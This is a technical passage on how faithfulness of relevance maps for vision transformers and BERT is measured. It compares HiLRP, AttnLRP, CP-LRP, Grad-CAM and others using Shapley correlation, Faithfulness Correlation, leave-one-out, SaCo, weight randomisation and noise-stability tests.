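
As a second check, *HiLRP* compares the maps with Shapley values, which it estimates by adding segments of each image in 64 random orders. The score is the rank correlation between these values and a map's segment scores. The results are averages over 50 images:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
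| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.06, so the interval for a difference between two independent scores would be about ±0.085. HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM is well within this uncertainty on Swin-T and, at 0.082, just within it on PVT-v2. The two methods were tested on the same images, so comparing them image by image might give a narrower interval. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP is clearly ahead of Grad-CAM, but its lead of 0.096 over SmoothGrad is barely larger than the uncertainty.

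The table does not include AttnLRP or its direct extension, so it can't show whether HiLRP's better conservation also improves agreement with Shapley values.

### Faithfulness Correlation

*HiLRP* also tested the methods with Faithfulness Correlation and concluded that this measure can't tell them apart on modern ViTs. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it as

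$$\mu=\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S})\right).$$

Here $S$ is a random set of a fixed number of pixels, and $x_S$ is the image with those pixels replaced by a fill value. For each of many such sets, the test adds up the relevance of the replaced pixels and records how far the output falls. The score is the correlation between the two across all sets. It is 1 if the fall is always proportional to the summed relevance, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

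*HiLRP* reports this score for 118 model-method pairs. The average score for each pair ranged from −0.072 to +0.085, while the scores for individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. *HiLRP* concludes from this comparison that the differences between methods are too small to distinguish from noise.

An average over many images varies less than the individual scores do. Averaging $n$ independent scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ gives a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. *HiLRP* reports 100 images for its full benchmark, so a standard deviation of 0.23 gives a standard error of 0.23/10 = 0.023. With 10,000 images the standard error would be 0.0023, although individual scores would vary as much as before.

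The highest average, 0.085, is therefore 3.7 standard errors above zero, and the lowest is 3.1 below. If the true averages for all 118 pairs were zero and the pairs were independent, the most extreme observed averages would typically lie about 0.06 from zero on either side by chance. The observed range is somewhat wider, so there may be a weak signal, but the correlations are too small for the measure to be of much practical use in this setting.

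*HiLRP* attributes the low scores to the models' robustness, because hiding part of an image barely changes their output. The test settings may matter as much. *HiLRP* computed its standard metrics with the software toolkit Quantus, which by default runs this test on 100 random sets of 224 pixels, painted black. With that default, each set hides less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, or on average about one pixel per patch in ViT-B/16. Even if the true correlation were zero, a correlation computed from 100 random sets would have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

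Bhatt and colleagues warned that sampling only some of the possible sets can make the estimate inaccurate. The score is also likely to depend on the fill value and on the size and number of the sets, according to *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, a Quantus notebook. The measure can separate methods in some settings. *H-Sets* (2026) introduces a method for finding groups of pixels that act together, and this method scored higher than its competitors on every dataset and network tested.

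Removal curves can still be informative on robust models. Suppose an image has 196 patches, 20 of which show a dog, and a ViT outputs a score of 1 if at least one dog patch is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding 20 patches at random will almost never remove all the dog patches, so the output almost never changes and there is no variation to correlate. A removal test with a good map hides the 20 dog patches first, and the score falls to 0 after 20 steps. If the least relevant patches are hidden first, the score stays at 1 until the last step. The perturbation gap is about 0.89, even though the model is very robust to random masking.

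Results on real models support this. On ViT-B/16, the gap was 6.19 for AttnLRP and 0.01 for a random order, with standard errors of at most 0.02. The Shapley comparison gives similar evidence for hierarchical models. Computing Shapley values also involves hiding parts of the image, and HiLRP's maps could not have reached a correlation of 0.5 with them if hiding those parts had only added noise to the outputs.

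*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of its examples, infidelity, compares predicted with observed changes, as Faithfulness Correlation does. Another, comprehensiveness, hides the highest-ranked features, as a removal test does. A map may therefore rank the regions well without predicting how much the output changes when a random set of pixels is removed.

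## Do perturbation scores agree with other tests of an LRP map?

Perturbation scores agree only partly with other tests. On the language model BERT, CP-LRP predicts the effect of removing a single word better than AttnLRP does, even on data where AttnLRP has the larger perturbation gap. On ViTs, a test that hides groups of pixels separately ranks most methods much as removal curves do, but it places CP-LRP close to random. Checks that randomise the model's weights or add noise to the image measure other properties, and some maps that do well on them do badly in removal tests.

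### Removing one part at a time

Leave-one-out (LOO) removes a single part of the input, records the change in the output, and restores the part before removing the next one:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. For a ViT with 196 patches, LOO takes 196 extra runs of the network, while LRP needs one backward pass. LRP would therefore be useful as a fast approximation to LOO. In a linear model, the two give the same scores if removing a part means setting it to zero.

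You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, measured how close the approximation is in BERT-base, which has 12 layers. They used one copy of the model trained on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and another trained on whole reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with the relevances for each text. They also ran removal tests in both orders:

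| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Perturbation gap, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Perturbation gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| LOO itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates much more strongly with leave-one-out (LOO) scores than AttnLRP does, although its gap in the removal test is slightly smaller. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with LOO are almost equal, and CP-LRP has the larger gap. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in removal tests, but in their results this is true only on SST.

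They then bypassed the softmax in some layers, as CP-LRP does, and kept AttnLRP's rules in the rest:

| Layers that bypass the softmax | Correlation with LOO, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
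| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the improvement in the correlation came from bypassing the softmax in the middle and late layers. Doing so in layers 7–12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55 but lowered the gap. On IMDB, bypassing the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation and raised the gap. The same change can therefore improve one score and worsen the other. Bypassing the softmax in layer 1 as well as layers 2–12 lowered the SST gap from 0.98 to 0.79, so AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is small compared with the effect of changing one layer.

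You et al. blame AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax, which describes small changes in the scores but can miss the effect of removing a token. They also argue that LRP spreads relevance evenly when all the scores are equal, even if the inputs are close to zero and have no effect. The second objection doesn't fit AttnLRP well, because its softmax rule assigns no relevance to a score of zero.

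None of these results come from a ViT, and nobody appears to have compared the two methods with LOO on one. The methods have nearly equal gaps on ViT-B/16, but their correlations with LOO could still differ there, as they did by 0.30 on SST, where the gaps were also close.

### Why single and cumulative removals disagree

LOO's own ranking had a smaller gap than both LRP methods, so agreement with LOO doesn't guarantee a good removal score. One reason is that patches can be redundant, like A and B in the earlier four-patch example. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so LOO gives C 0.4 and the other three patches 0.

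Leave-one-out (LOO) ranks C first and can't distinguish A and B from the useless patch D. LOO's gap is between −0.8 and 1.2, depending on how the test orders the three tied patches, while the ranking ABCD has a gap of 1.6. Shapley values, which *HiLRP* used as a reference, give A and B 0.5 each.

On IMDB, the size of the removed parts also differed. You et al. computed LOO for single tokens, but hid blocks of 16 tokens to produce their removal curves. The effect of hiding a block needn't equal the sum of the effects of hiding its tokens one at a time.

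Attention complicates even a single removal, because the remaining weights grow to fill the space. If a head has weights $s_i$, values $v_i$ and output $O$, masking token $i$ lowers the output by

$$\frac{s_i\,(v_i-O)}{1-s_i}.$$

In the earlier head with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, values of 4 and 0, and an output of 3, masking the first token lowers the output by 3, and masking the second raises it by 1. CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 3 to the first token's value, which matches LOO, but 0 to the second token. AttnLRP also assigns zero relevance to the second token's key and value, so neither method shows that the second token reduces the output.

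These examples explain how the two kinds of test can disagree, but not why CP-LRP in particular comes closer to LOO on SST.

### Two networks that compute the same function

LOO depends only on a network's outputs, so it gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. This property is called implementation invariance. LRP uses the values inside the network, so it can violate implementation invariance.

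You and colleagues demonstrate this with the product of three inputs, 2, 3 and 4. One network computes (2 × 3) × 4 and the other 2 × (3 × 4). Both output 24. AttnLRP's even split gives the two networks different relevances:

| Method | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| LOO, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |

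In the first network, the input 4 gets half of the 24, and the other two inputs share the rest. In the second, the input 2 gets half. The Shapley values for three factors are 8 each, so applying the even split twice doesn't produce them. The LOO values sum to 72, so a method that conserves relevance can't match their size, though equal shares of 8 would match their proportions.

You et al. trained a one-layer attention model without softmax to classify handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Without softmax, computing $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ gives the same output, but AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out (LOO) scores were 0.07 and −0.07.

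Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with LOO was −0.37, so invariance does not guarantee agreement with LOO. A rule that always treats the left factor as constant, much as CP-LRP treats attention weights, would also pass the three-number example. It would give all 24 units to the input 4 in both networks, although the other two inputs matter just as much.

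In a standard ViT, the softmax sits between the two matrix products, so they can't be regrouped. The problem is more relevant to models with linear attention, such as EfficientViT. You et al. suggest propagating relevance through larger attention blocks in one step. Researchers already do something similar in convolutional networks when they merge batch normalisation with the layer before it.

### Comparing groups of pixels with SaCo

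Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, also object to cumulative removal. A most-relevant-first test removes an elephant before it reaches the sky behind it, so the test can't measure how much the sky mattered by itself. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), hides groups of pixels separately.

SaCo sorts the pixels by relevance and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size. It fills one group with the image's mean value, records the drop $\Delta_i$ in the predicted class's probability, and restores the group before hiding the next. If $s_i$ is the total relevance of group $i$, the coefficient is

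$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if }\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j,\\-1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have relevances of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding each one lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The first group correctly has the largest effect, so its differences in relevance from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group has a smaller effect than the third despite its higher relevance, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. Dividing by the sum of the three differences gives (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random maps average about 0.

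Wu and colleagues want larger differences in relevance to correspond to larger differences in effect, but the SaCo formula checks this only partly, because it uses the size of the relevance differences but only the order of the effects. Drops of 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498 would still give the example map a perfect score. Adding the same relevance to every pixel also leaves the score unchanged, so SaCo can't test whether a map sums to the logit.

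The table gives SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, next to the perturbation gaps that Chefer and colleagues reported for ViT-B:

| Method | SaCo, 5 groups | SaCo, 10 groups | SaCo, 20 groups | Perturbation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-only successor to Transformer Attribution | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 | 37.29 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 | 37.13 |
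| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 | 30.85 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 33.05 |
| Last-block attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 | 21.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 7.46 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 | – |
| Full LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 1.55 |

Wu and colleagues stress that SaCo had correlations of only 0.18–0.22 with four removal measures, while those measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. However, these correlations compare scores image by image. When scores are averaged across images, SaCo and the perturbation gap rank the seven methods in the same order, except that partial LRP and rollout swap places.

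Wu and colleagues also found that random maps could beat partial LRP and Transformer Attribution on removal measures. For one photograph of a linnet, hiding the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 even when the pixels were ranked at random. This is a good argument against relying on a single removal order, but not against the perturbation gap, because that gap is close to zero for a random map.

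SaCo and the perturbation tests disagree most clearly on CP-LRP. Its SaCo score is no better than random, but on ViT-B/16 with the ε-rule its perturbation gap was about the same as that of the gradient-only successor, which ranks first on SaCo. Negative relevance may explain this. Under SaCo, hiding the most negative pixels should do the least damage. If the network is sensitive to those pixels, hiding them may do as much damage as hiding the most positive ones, and SaCo gives the comparison between these two groups the greatest weight. This would fit the earlier finding that CP-LRP with the ε-rule was poor at identifying unimportant pixels. Wu and colleagues used the original 2022 method as their reference for CP-LRP and did not test AttnLRP, so their scores provide little evidence about the γ-rule versions.

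### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that changes the model instead of hiding parts of the image. It replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, either in one layer alone or in progressively more layers, and compares the new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that hardly changes can't reveal much about what the model learned.

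*Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the cumulative randomisation test, starting at the output, to ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet images. It also tested removal and stability under noise with the same settings. The first column below is the rank correlation between the absolute relevances before and after randomisation. The second is the area under the first fifth of the most-relevant-first curve, in logits. The third is the average relative change in the map when the image contains random noise.

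| Method | Similarity after randomisation (0 means unrelated) | Most-relevant-first area (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 | 0.92 |
| Gradient-only successor | −0.009 | 7.62 | 0.37 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.027 | 6.64 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.120 | 8.06 | 0.12 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 6.43 | 0.34 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.165 | 6.88 | 0.38 |
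| Transformer Attribution | −0.175 | 7.60 | 0.51 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 0.454 | 6.97 | 0.12 |

The plain gradient does best in the randomisation test and worst in the removal test. AttnLRP has the best removal score, but its maps remain weakly similar to the originals after randomisation. The αβ-rule, here with α = 2 and β = 1, retains by far the most similarity. This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the rule is insensitive to the last layers of convolutional networks. Yet it has a better removal score than Transformer Attribution, so a good removal score doesn't guarantee that a map depends strongly on the learned weights.

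However, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that random noise in a map can lower its similarity and so improve its score. It also shows, using LRP on the convolutional network VGG-16, that randomising from the top changes some activation statistics only mildly, so a map with little noise can reasonably keep some of its structure. The ViT experiment also left the query, key and value layers, the normalisation layers and the position vectors as trained, so AttnLRP's 0.124 is not a clear failure.

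The result of the randomisation check also depends on how the maps are compared. KernelSHAP's maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.13, but a correlation of 0.87 when *Playing the network backward* compared their edges. KernelSHAP divides the image into segments before it runs the model, so the same outlines appear in both maps. *HiLRP* reports that its maps for hierarchical models pass the randomisation check.

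### Stability under noise

Some researchers call a map "faithful" if it stays the same when the image changes slightly. In 2024, Hu and colleagues defined a "Faithful ViT" as one whose predictions and most relevant positions both remain similar for all images within a small distance of the original. To achieve this, they add noise to the image, then remove the noise with a diffusion model before the ViT processes the image.

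Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, reproduced the work and found that this definition emphasises stability alone, so they prefer to call the result a "robust ViT". A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would satisfy the requirement on relevant positions without explaining anything.

Kurek and colleagues confirmed that denoising made Transformer Attribution's maps more robust to adversarial attacks, though denoising barely changed how much LRP's maps overlapped with the objects. But robustness to an attack doesn't show that a map identifies what the prediction depends on. In the ViT-B/16 comparison above, rollout was among the most stable methods but had one of the worst removal scores. A faithful map should change under noise if the noise changes which parts of the image the model relies on.
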